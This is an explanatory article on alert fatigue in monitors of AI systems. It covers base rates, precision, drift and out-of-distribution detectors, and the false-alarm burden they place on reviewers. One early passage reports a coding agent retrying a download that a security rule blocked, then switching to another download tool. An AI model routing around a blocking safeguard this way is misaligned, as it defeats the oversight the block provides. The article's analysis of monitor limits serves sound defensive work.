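# Alert fatigue in AI monitoring: why general anomaly detectors raise too many alarms, and what a threat-specific detector requires

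## What does a monitor of an AI system do, and what is alert fatigue?

Organisations that run AI systems usually monitor them while they work. A monitor is software that scores a system's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions, and raises an alert when a score passes a set limit, called the threshold. People then read some or all of the alerts. This arrangement comes from computer security, where a team of analysts called a security operations centre (SOC) investigates an organisation's alerts. Hospitals use similar alerts, such as bedside alarms and pop-up warnings about drugs. Much of the research on people who stop answering alerts comes from these two fields.

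### One command, from log to verdict

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos (2026), includes a log of one such agent, OpenAI's Codex, trying to install the programming language Python on a Windows machine. The agent downloaded the installer from Python's own website using certutil, a Windows utility for handling certificates that can also download files. The download was legitimate, but intruders often use certutil because it is already on the machine, and Sophos' software had a rule against using it this way. If the developer had asked for Python and approved the installation, the command would be unusual but authorised.

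An agent's action first leaves a record. An ordinary log records that a process started, with its command line and the time, 06:47:35 in this case. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex in-house, points out that such logs mostly show what happened, and defenders have to work out why. Codex can export a fuller record, with the user's prompts, the decisions to approve or refuse a tool, the result of each tool call and the connections that the network filter allowed or denied.

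Next, the monitor scores the record. A rule like Sophos' gives one of two results, match or no match. Other monitors give a number, such as 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how unusual the command is among everything that developers at this company ran last month. If the operator has set the alert threshold at 0.8, a score of 0.91 raises an alert, which is a short entry with the time, the machine, the command, the score or rule name, and often a severity grade. A lower threshold would catch more real threats but also flag more harmless commands.

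Some monitors also stop the action. Sophos runs both blocking rules and silent ones that only keep a record. In this case, one harmless task led to a series of rule hits. After the rule blocked certutil, Codex tried again one second later with a different output path. About ten minutes later, it tried several more variations and then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files, which a different rule blocked.

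The alerts join a queue for triage, the first review, in which someone decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes SOCs where tier 1 analysts do this triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for threats that have not triggered an alert.

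The analyst who opens the certutil alert has to find out whether anybody intended the activity, and that requires knowing the organization. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One remembered a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, although the networking team sat right next to them.

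The certutil alert takes less investigation when the analyst has the agent's log, which shows both the request for Python and the approval. The analyst dismisses the alert. If the log had shown no request for Python, or had shown a web page with hidden instructions to fetch a file, the analyst would have escalated the same command to tier 2. At OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team, who separate expected agent behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that warrants escalation. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on Sophos' findings, observed that downloads of this sort now come from harmless agents, agents that attackers run and agents that attackers have hijacked, so an analyst can infer less from the download alone than before.

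### What the monitor compares an event with

A drift detector is a statistical test that compares a batch of recent production data with a reference set and alerts when the two differ. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead scores each input by how far it lies from the reference data, without any description of what a threat looks like. Both can react to benign novelty, meaning harmless events that differ from the reference data. A company would see many such events in the first week its developers use a new coding agent.

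Other monitors start from some idea of harm. Developers train a guard model on conversations labeled safe or unsafe to judge whether new ones are unsafe. A general language model can do a similar job by following written instructions and reading the record of what an agent has done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this type for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before a potentially risky action runs, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from this second model so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than its inputs or outputs.

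### Four numbers from one table

The same counts describe how well a monitor performs, whatever its method. In an invented example, a monitor watches 1,000 agent actions, 50 of which are real threats.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| No alert | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all monitored events that are real threats: 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
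- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real threats that the monitor flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor flags: 38 / 950 = 4%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern real threats: 40 / 78, or about 51%.

Recall and the false positive rate each use counts from only one column of the table, but precision uses counts from both, so it also depends on the base rate and falls as threats become rarer.

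Published "false positive" figures don't all divide by the same total. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms at their SOC were false positives. That is a share of alerts, so precision was 1%, but the false positive rate could still be tiny. In the table, the same share is 38 / 78, or 49%, for a monitor whose false positive rate is only 4%. Ndichu and colleagues use the term for the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious, which measures the analyst's mistakes rather than the monitor's. Anthropic's usage agrees with the table. Its false positive rate is the fraction of benign actions that its classifier blocks, and its false negative rate, which is one minus recall, is the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through.

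### Three ways for an alert to be unwanted

The 38 in the table combines different kinds of alert, and the difference matters to whoever has to fix the monitor. Some are false alarms in the plain sense, meaning that the thing the rule looks for did not happen. A user's post titled *FP*, on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes what looks like one. The rule was meant to catch attackers who disguise command names with wildcard characters. The asterisk set it off when Claude Code searched for "python*" to check which versions of Python the machine had.

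A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its rule but has a legitimate explanation. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees complained about a rule that detects outdated and vulnerable versions of Java. Its alerts were always correct but very numerous, because many companies knowingly run old Java. The certutil download is another example, as is another Sophos case in which Claude Code, using a browser automation add-on, decrypted sensitive data that the browser had stored. Sophos judged that the activity was almost certainly benign but that the rule had fired correctly, since it exists to stop the decryption of browser credentials.

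False alarms and benign triggers can be hard to tell apart. One interviewee had a customer who sold a "drop table", presumably a side table that folds down. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table of data, so every sale raised an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. Alahmadi and colleagues mention the case while discussing benign triggers, and the rule did match the words it looks for. But if the rule is meant to detect SQL injection, these were false alarms.

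Failed attempts are different, because somebody did mean harm. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of the SOC at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, Yang, Chen and colleagues call an attack a "true attack" only if the attacker compromised a system or caused damage. They call the rest "attack attempts". With a chatbot, an attack attempt would be a user pasting in a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, and still being refused. Whether an alert about this is unwanted depends on what the team wants to know. If the team is looking only for successful compromises, the alert is a false positive and lowers the monitor's precision. A team that wants to know who is trying would count the same alert as a hit, so the measured precision would be higher with the same software.

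Failed attacks can be worth monitoring because a successful one may follow. In November 2021 an attacker tried and failed to break into several of the centre's servers. At 03:42 the next morning the same attacker got in through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later was downloading files to the server.

Each kind of unwanted alert needs a different fix. False alarms need a better rule, and benign triggers need context or an exception. Anthropic's monitor, for example, by default lets an agent install software packages that the project already lists. For failed attempts, it helps if the rule distinguishes them from successful ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, found that rules without this distinction cause analysts significantly more work.

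### Fatigue, overload and distrust

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention or response that people give to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, tried to harmonise the definitions in the medical literature but found this difficult because a significant portion of the publications described the term loosely or did not formally define it. The descriptions it collected mix causes and effects: an excess of alarms, sensory overload, slow responses, scepticism towards the system and staff switching alarms off.

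Overload, in the everyday sense, means having more alerts than a team has time to read. A team that receives 800 alerts in a shift and has time for 500 will leave 300 unread, however carefully it reads the rest. Two of the formal measures in Ndichu and colleagues' survey help to distinguish overload from fatigue. The uninvestigated rate is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, here 300 / 800, or 37.5%. The loss of decision quality over a shift is ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after working for a time t. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, ΔQ is 15 percentage points. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as any one of their measures exceeding a site's tolerance, so the attentive team with 300 unread alerts could already qualify. It seems better to call that team's problem overload, because more staff would solve it but might not prevent a drop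 in accuracy.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that could explain this decline. One is cognitive overload, in which people lack the time or mental resources to pick the informative alerts out of the uninformative ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert works best when new and steadily less well as people see it repeatedly. Overload would be a reason to remove useless alerts, and desensitisation would be a reason to retire old ones or change how they look. Ancker and colleagues found partial support for overload and no sign of desensitisation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians, although they could follow only six newly introduced reminders over time.

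Distrust of a poor detector can look like alert fatigue, since both lead people to dismiss alerts. Someone who has learnt that a detector is nearly always wrong may be acting sensibly by giving its alerts little time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the record system's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Reasoned distrust should apply to one detector and lift when that detector improves. Fatigue isn't limited in this way and can spread to alerts that deserve attention. In practice the two overlap because, as Ancker and colleagues note, people can learn that an alarm is unreliable without being conscious of it.

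A high rate of dismissal therefore proves little by itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. These requests are similar to alerts in the attention they require, and since most of them concern safe commands, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A better test is to include a request that users should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions that each included a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

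That drop is consistent with fatigue. The starting figure is perhaps more surprising, because more than four in five early testers let the command through before a long session could have tired them. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or cared less about a test environment than they would about their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with its own automatic monitor.

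### Two meanings of "specificity"

In statistics, specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so the monitor in the table has a specificity of 96%. People who write detection rules instead use the word to mean how narrowly a rule is aimed. *Ruling the Unruly* uses this second meaning when it describes a trade-off between specificity and coverage. Rules that match some general characteristic to try to catch more also create significantly more work.

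A monitor can have high statistical specificity without targeting a specific threat. An OOD detector that stays silent on 99.9% of harmless events has a statistical specificity of 99.9%, even though it looks for anything unusual. "Threat-specific" is the clearer term for the design goal. A threat-specific detector fires on one threat class, a defined kind of harmful event with stated criteria for what counts as an instance, and stays silent on everything else, including events that are new but harmless. A narrow rule can still fall short of that standard. Sophos' rule on browser credentials detects their decryption, but browser-automation tools decrypt them as well as thieves, so the rule is specific to decryption rather than theft.

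## Why can an accurate detector produce mostly false alerts?

The invented monitor in the table above caught 80% of threats and flagged 4% of harmless actions. One action in twenty was a threat, which gave the monitor a precision of 51%. Suppose it moves, with both rates unchanged, to a company where only one action in a thousand is a threat. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 80 of the 100 threats and 3,996 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so its precision falls to about 2%.

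### Precision from Bayes' rule

Developers can measure the probability of an alert given a threat. A reviewer wants to know the reverse, the probability of a threat given an alert, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. An event picked at random has a probability πR of being a threat that raises an alert, and a probability (1 − π)F of being harmless and raising one anyway. Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

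precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

true alerts / false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × [R / F]

The first bracket is the odds that an event is a threat before the monitor checks it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a threat is to trigger an alert than a harmless event is. For the monitor in the table, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20. After an alert, odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19, and odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999.

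For half of all alerts to be real, the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) has to equal the odds against a threat. If one event in 100,000 is a threat, that ratio must be about 100,000. Recall can't exceed 1, so the false positive rate can't exceed about 1 in 100,000. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio of true to false alerts, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering the false positive rate.

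People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge what an alert means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 9,999 who are healthy.

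*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behavior from an agent's early steps, applies the same arithmetic to language models. If 8% of queries are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 44%. Under the benchmark's lenient standard, an informative monitor misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. None of the models met this standard. Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical cases with a precision of 35%, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alerts but missed 31%.

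Even 8% is a high base rate. It comes from studies of what users ask chatbots, and the benchmark uses it as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would raise about 11,000 false alerts for every true one.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, a figure he drew from an earlier study of intrusion traces. Twenty of the million records would then come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

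Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore raise one false alarm a day. With perfect recall it would also raise two true alarms, so its precision would be 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would be 1.4 / (1.4 + 1), or 58%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, for a precision of at most 2%.

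One security officer might manage to read 102 alarms, but Axelsson worried that the officer would soon learn to ignore them. He thought even 50% false alarms would be too many for most people. He had no experiments on security staff to support this. The longer version of his article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), relies instead on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships.

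The longer version also compares the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Three other detectors came close to the target, but the evidence for one of them needs particular caution. That detector performed best in an evaluation of detectors that look for known attacks, conducted for DARPA, the US defence research agency. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their test data. Axelsson also suspected that the attacks differed between the training and test data but the harmless traffic did not. The test may therefore have left out new kinds of harmless traffic, which also cause false alarms.

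### What counts as one event

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on Axelsson's choice of ten records as the unit, and he admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue". If the detector instead gave one verdict per user per day, it would have about 24 harmless user-days and two intrusions to judge. One false alarm a day would then be a false positive rate of 1 in 24, or about 4%, which sounds far easier to achieve.

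A false-alarm target may be no easier to meet when it is set per user-day instead of per event. Each user-day contains roughly 4,000 of Axelsson's events, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 events, independently of one another, will wrongly flag about 4% of user-days. The security officer still gets the same one false alarm a day. Comparing false alerts per day with real threats per day is therefore safer. Axelsson similarly concluded that the number of false alarms matters in relation to the number of intrusions a detector can be expected to find.

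The unit a detector judges does matter in practice when false alarms cluster. Codex triggered a series of rule hits during one attempt to install Python, and a monitor that judged whole sessions could have raised a single alert. Longer units also give the detector more evidence, but a detector that waits until the end of the day to judge may raise its alert after the intruder has left.

Precision can also be misleadingly high when a detector classifies small units, such as single records. If Axelsson's detector worked this way, it would raise 20 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 67%. But the 20 true alerts come from only two intrusions, so an officer who merged the alerts from each intrusion would have 12 cases to investigate, of which two would be real.

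In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) repeated the exercise with network packets, the small pieces of data that computers send each other. He started from a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a good result by published standards, raises about 442,700 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, reviewing them all takes nearly 37,000 analysts per shift, or about 147,000 over four shifts.

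No team would investigate packets one at a time, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions. If 100 packets made up one session and the 0.37% still applied, the detector would raise about 4,400 false alerts an hour. The campus would need roughly 370 analysts a shift, which it could not afford either. Erbacher's headline figure is best read as a warning about applying a percentage from a research paper to a very large stream.

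Axelsson's estimate of the number of intrusions is also uncertain, and he called it subjective. If a team also wants alerts about failed attempts, and this raises the total to detect from two a day to 200, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough for a precision of 67%, but the team would have 300 alerts a day to read.

### Ten million conversations a day

An AI service can have many more events to monitor than Axelsson's installation. Suppose a company's chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 / 100,089, or 0.09%.

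If each alert takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift without breaks, and the company needs about 2,085 reviewers a day. If it has only enough staff to review 500 alerts a day, and they choose these at random, they will find about one real threat every two days, while 100 occur every day.

It makes more sense to begin with the number of alerts that the team can read. Write N for the number of events a day and B for the review budget, the number of alerts the team can handle. The total number of alerts is N[πR + (1 − π)F]. Setting this equal to B and solving for F gives

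F = (B/N − πR) / (1 − π)

With a budget of 500 alerts, F = (500 − 90) / 9,999,900, so the monitor can flag only about 4 in every 100,000 harmless conversations. The table below shows how the workload changes with the false positive rate if recall stays at 90%.

| False positive rate | Alerts per day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,089 | 0.09% | about 2,085 |
| 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | about 210 |
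| 0.01% | 1,090 | 8% | 23 |
| 0.0041% | 500 | 18% | 11 |
| 0.0009% | 180 | 50% | 4 |

Holding recall at 90% as false alerts fall is optimistic, because raising an existing detector's threshold to reduce them also makes it miss more threats. How many more depends on how the scores of harmful and harmless conversations overlap, which the budget equation doesn't include.

Even at 500 alerts a day, 82% are false. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed threat would cause and whether reviewers stay attentive, so a team may need a target for precision as well as a limit on daily alerts.

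### Many tests, every day

A drift detector raises false alerts for a related reason. For each comparison, it usually calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. At the 5% level, the detector raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in twenty gives a false alert when there is no drift.

At a 5% false alert rate, one test a day would give about one false alert every three weeks. But a monitor may track many features of its data, such as message length, language or the share of requests that contain code. If it tests 200 independent features once a day, the team can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alerts a day, and the chance of a day without any is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If the features are related, the average is still ten a day, but the alerts bunch together, so some days are quiet and on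 others dozens of features seem to change at once.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Here the team tests each feature at 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The chance of any false alert on a given day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. The correction covers only one day's tests, so the team should still expect one or two false alerts a month.

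The stricter level also makes the test miss more real changes. Suppose a feature shifts enough to move its test statistic by three standard errors on average. A two-sided test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.96 and detects the shift about 85% of the time. At the corrected level, the threshold rises to 3.66 and recall drops to about 25%. A larger batch would recover some of the lost recall but would take longer to collect.

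In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) measured false alarms from five common drift detectors. Singh used about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a standard dataset about people's jobs and earnings. In each run, the detectors examined one batch a day for 30 days. Batches ranged from 50 to 500 records and came from the same distribution as the reference set, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each run with five random seeds. In separate runs, Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years to test whether the detectors detected the change.

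The population stability index (PSI) and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compare one feature at a time. PSI sorts values into bins and adds up (a − e) × ln(a / e) over the bins, where a and e are the shares of the new and reference data in each bin. The KS test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) each measure a distance between the two datasets using all features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if it separates them too well.

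| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Recall for a 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

PSI did badly on small batches because its usual alarm threshold, 0.2, is the same for every batch size. With ten bins and a batch of 50, each bin should hold five records, but chance alone will often put two or eight in a bin. The average PSI without any drift is roughly 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. MMD almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed every shift in age.

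The results for the Bonferroni correction are harder to trust. Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it at every batch size. The uncorrected KS counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, or 15 in 30, but the KS test never averaged more than 0.4. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both sets of runs. The study is good evidence that PSI needs larger batches, but it doesn't show how much the correction helps or how much it reduces recall.

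### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Developers often summarise a detector in one number, but several common measures barely reflect how well it detects rare threats. Accuracy, for example, is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. A chatbot monitor that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.999% of the conversations in the example. Erbacher objects that accuracy gives a correctly ignored harmless event the same weight as a detected attack, although the first has no value to a security team.

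AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a better measure of how well a detector ranks events. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold becomes more lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this probability doesn't depend on the base rate, AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors on different datasets but doesn't indicate their precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools for predicting violence, estimates that an AUROC of 0.70 can correspond to a precision of about 70% at a base rate of 50%, 25% at a base rate of 10%, and 10% at a base rate of 3%.

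AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody could use. The chatbot's reviewers can handle a false positive rate of at most 0.004%, so they can use only the first 0.004% of the curve's horizontal axis. A detector could catch nothing in that range and lose only 0.00004 of its AUROC.

Research on OOD detectors commonly reports the false positive rate at 95% recall, as *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes. This measure describes a single threshold, but one chosen to reach 95% recall rather than to fit the review budget. Two invented detectors for the chatbot show how both measures can mislead. Detector A scores every harmful conversation above 99% of harmless ones but below the other 1%, which may just be unusual. Detector B scores 60% of harmful conversations above all harmless ones but can't distinguish the other 40% from harmless ones.

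| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate at 95% recall | 1% | 87.5% |
| Threats among the day's 500 highest scores | 0 of 100 | about 60 of 100 |

A looks much better on both research measures, yet its reviewers would have to read 100,000 harmless conversations before reaching the first threat.

Real detectors show milder versions of the same gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the activations of language-model agents. One that combined activations with observable behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%. At 10 million conversations a day, a 5% rate would mean about half a million false alerts daily.

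*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors of agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in a web page, email or other tool output. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions are attacks, it raises 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and 12.2 are false for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision is 0.4%. The choice of harmless sessions mattered about as much as the attack rate. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions but 3.9% against harmless sessions chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

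Most published tests would not reveal this problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets, and that no evaluation varied this share. The problem predates language models. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one threat per 100 harmless events, where the receiver operating characteristic curve looks excellent but precision is low.

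A precision-recall curve helps expose the problem, as in Arp and colleagues' example, but precision still depends on the base rate in the test set. A curve from a test with 1% threats will overstate the precision of a detector that has to find one threat in 100,000. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) evaluates its strongest monitors with a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This range is closer to practical use, although even a 0.1% rate means 10,000 false alerts a day for the chatbot. The most direct measure is recall at the false positive rate that the review budget allows.

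Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. Abbasi and colleagues' best detector in one test flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but they calculate that its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, it would raise 40,000 false alerts a day on the chatbot. A developer needs about 75,000 harmless conversations with no false alerts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4 in 100,000.

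Those conversations also have to resemble the ones the monitor will check. NIST (2003), the US standards institute, warned that an intrusion detector's false positive rate may differ on every network, and that there is no standard network. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the simple detector wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions when it could identify all the agents' tools, and 66% at the same threshold when all the tool names were hidden.

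## What does an out-of-distribution detector measure?

The calculations above take a detector's recall and false positive rate as given. For an OOD detector, both depend on how well its score happens to separate harmful events from harmless ones. The common OOD scores measure a classifier's uncertainty, a distance between activations, or how predictable a text is, and none of these is a measure of harm.

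### Four common scores

Maximum softmax probability and energy both need a classifier. Suppose a company trains one to sort customers' messages into billing, technical problems and cancellations. For each message x, the classifier computes a number fₖ for every label k, called a logit, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for that label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

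p(k | x) = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. A low value suggests that the classifier can't decide between its labels, so a detector can use 1 − MSP as its alarm score. Energy uses the same logits without turning them into shares:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Energy is high when the classifier finds little evidence for any label. Three invented messages show how the two scores differ.

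| Message | Logits | 1 − MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly about billing | 5, 1, 0 | 0.02 | −5.0 |
| About billing and a technical fault | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | −5.7 |
| In Icelandic, which the training data barely covered | 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.9 |

The customer message "the app froze and charged me twice" could produce the logits in the second row. It is harmless and ordinary, but it scores high on 1 − MSP because two labels fit. Energy handles it better because both labels have strong evidence, but energy gives a high score to the harmless message in Icelandic. A message from a fraudster who invents a double charge to get a refund would probably produce the logits in the first row, which score low on both measures.

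Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations instead. The developer records the activations z for the reference data, often from the layer just before the output, and calculates the mean μ꜀ for each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

D²(x) = min꜀ (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)

The matrix makes the distance depend on direction. If the reference activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 3 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 36 if it lies along the second. A coding agent's first project in COBOL, an old programming language, could produce activations far from every mean and still be harmless. A command to delete old log files could produce activations close to a mean, whether it comes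 from an administrator freeing up disk space or an intruder removing evidence.

Perplexity needs a language model but no labels. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, perplexity is 20, as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely options. A customer who pastes a software licence key into a harmless message raises its perplexity, because random characters are unpredictable. A phishing email that asks the reader to "click here to verify your account" has low perplexity because its wording is so common.

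### Uncertain, distant or unfamiliar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases follow from what the scores measure. MSP and energy reflect how a classifier divides inputs among the labels it knows, not whether an input came from the reference distribution. Mahalanobis distance rates inputs with distant activations as unfamiliar, but a model only learns activations that help with its own task.

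Most of their experiments use image classifiers. In one, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. Its confidence that the dogs were trucks was almost indistinguishable from its confidence about real trucks. In another, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two largely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

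The same problem occurred with larger classifiers. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of its pictures show several objects at once, and classifiers gave these higher uncertainty scores, even though they count as familiar because they belong to ImageNet. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could distinguish these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from other classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures. Classifiers often assigned them to a known class with high confidence, and uncertainty scores did no better than chance at detecting them.

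Li and colleagues then tested 14 models on three sets of unfamiliar pictures, with the threshold set so that 5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures raised an alert. With MSP, on average 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures raised no alert, so the detector caught about a third. The paper calls the 66.5% a false positive rate because researchers in this field often use "positive" for a familiar input, the reverse of its meaning in security monitoring.

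For Mahalanobis distance, Li and colleagues separated two sources of error. One is that the activations sometimes don't contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. To estimate this error, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both groups. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because the unfamiliar group isn't available in advance. Even this classifier made mistakes on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, and a more flexible one might find differences that it missed.

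In other cases the activations contain the difference, but the distance also includes many irrelevant directions. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

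One experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 5% alert rate for familiar text, it flagged only 4% to 5% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance. It flagged 12% to 17% of pairs based on Wikipedia questions according to the paper's detailed results, although the main text implies less than 8%.

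### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger models help. With MSP, the share of ImageNet-OOD pictures that escaped detection fell from 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large one trained on internet-scale data. But Li and colleagues estimate that any score based on the large model's activations would still have at least 5% error. The gains from scale may also overstate how well a detector handles truly new inputs, because detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come.

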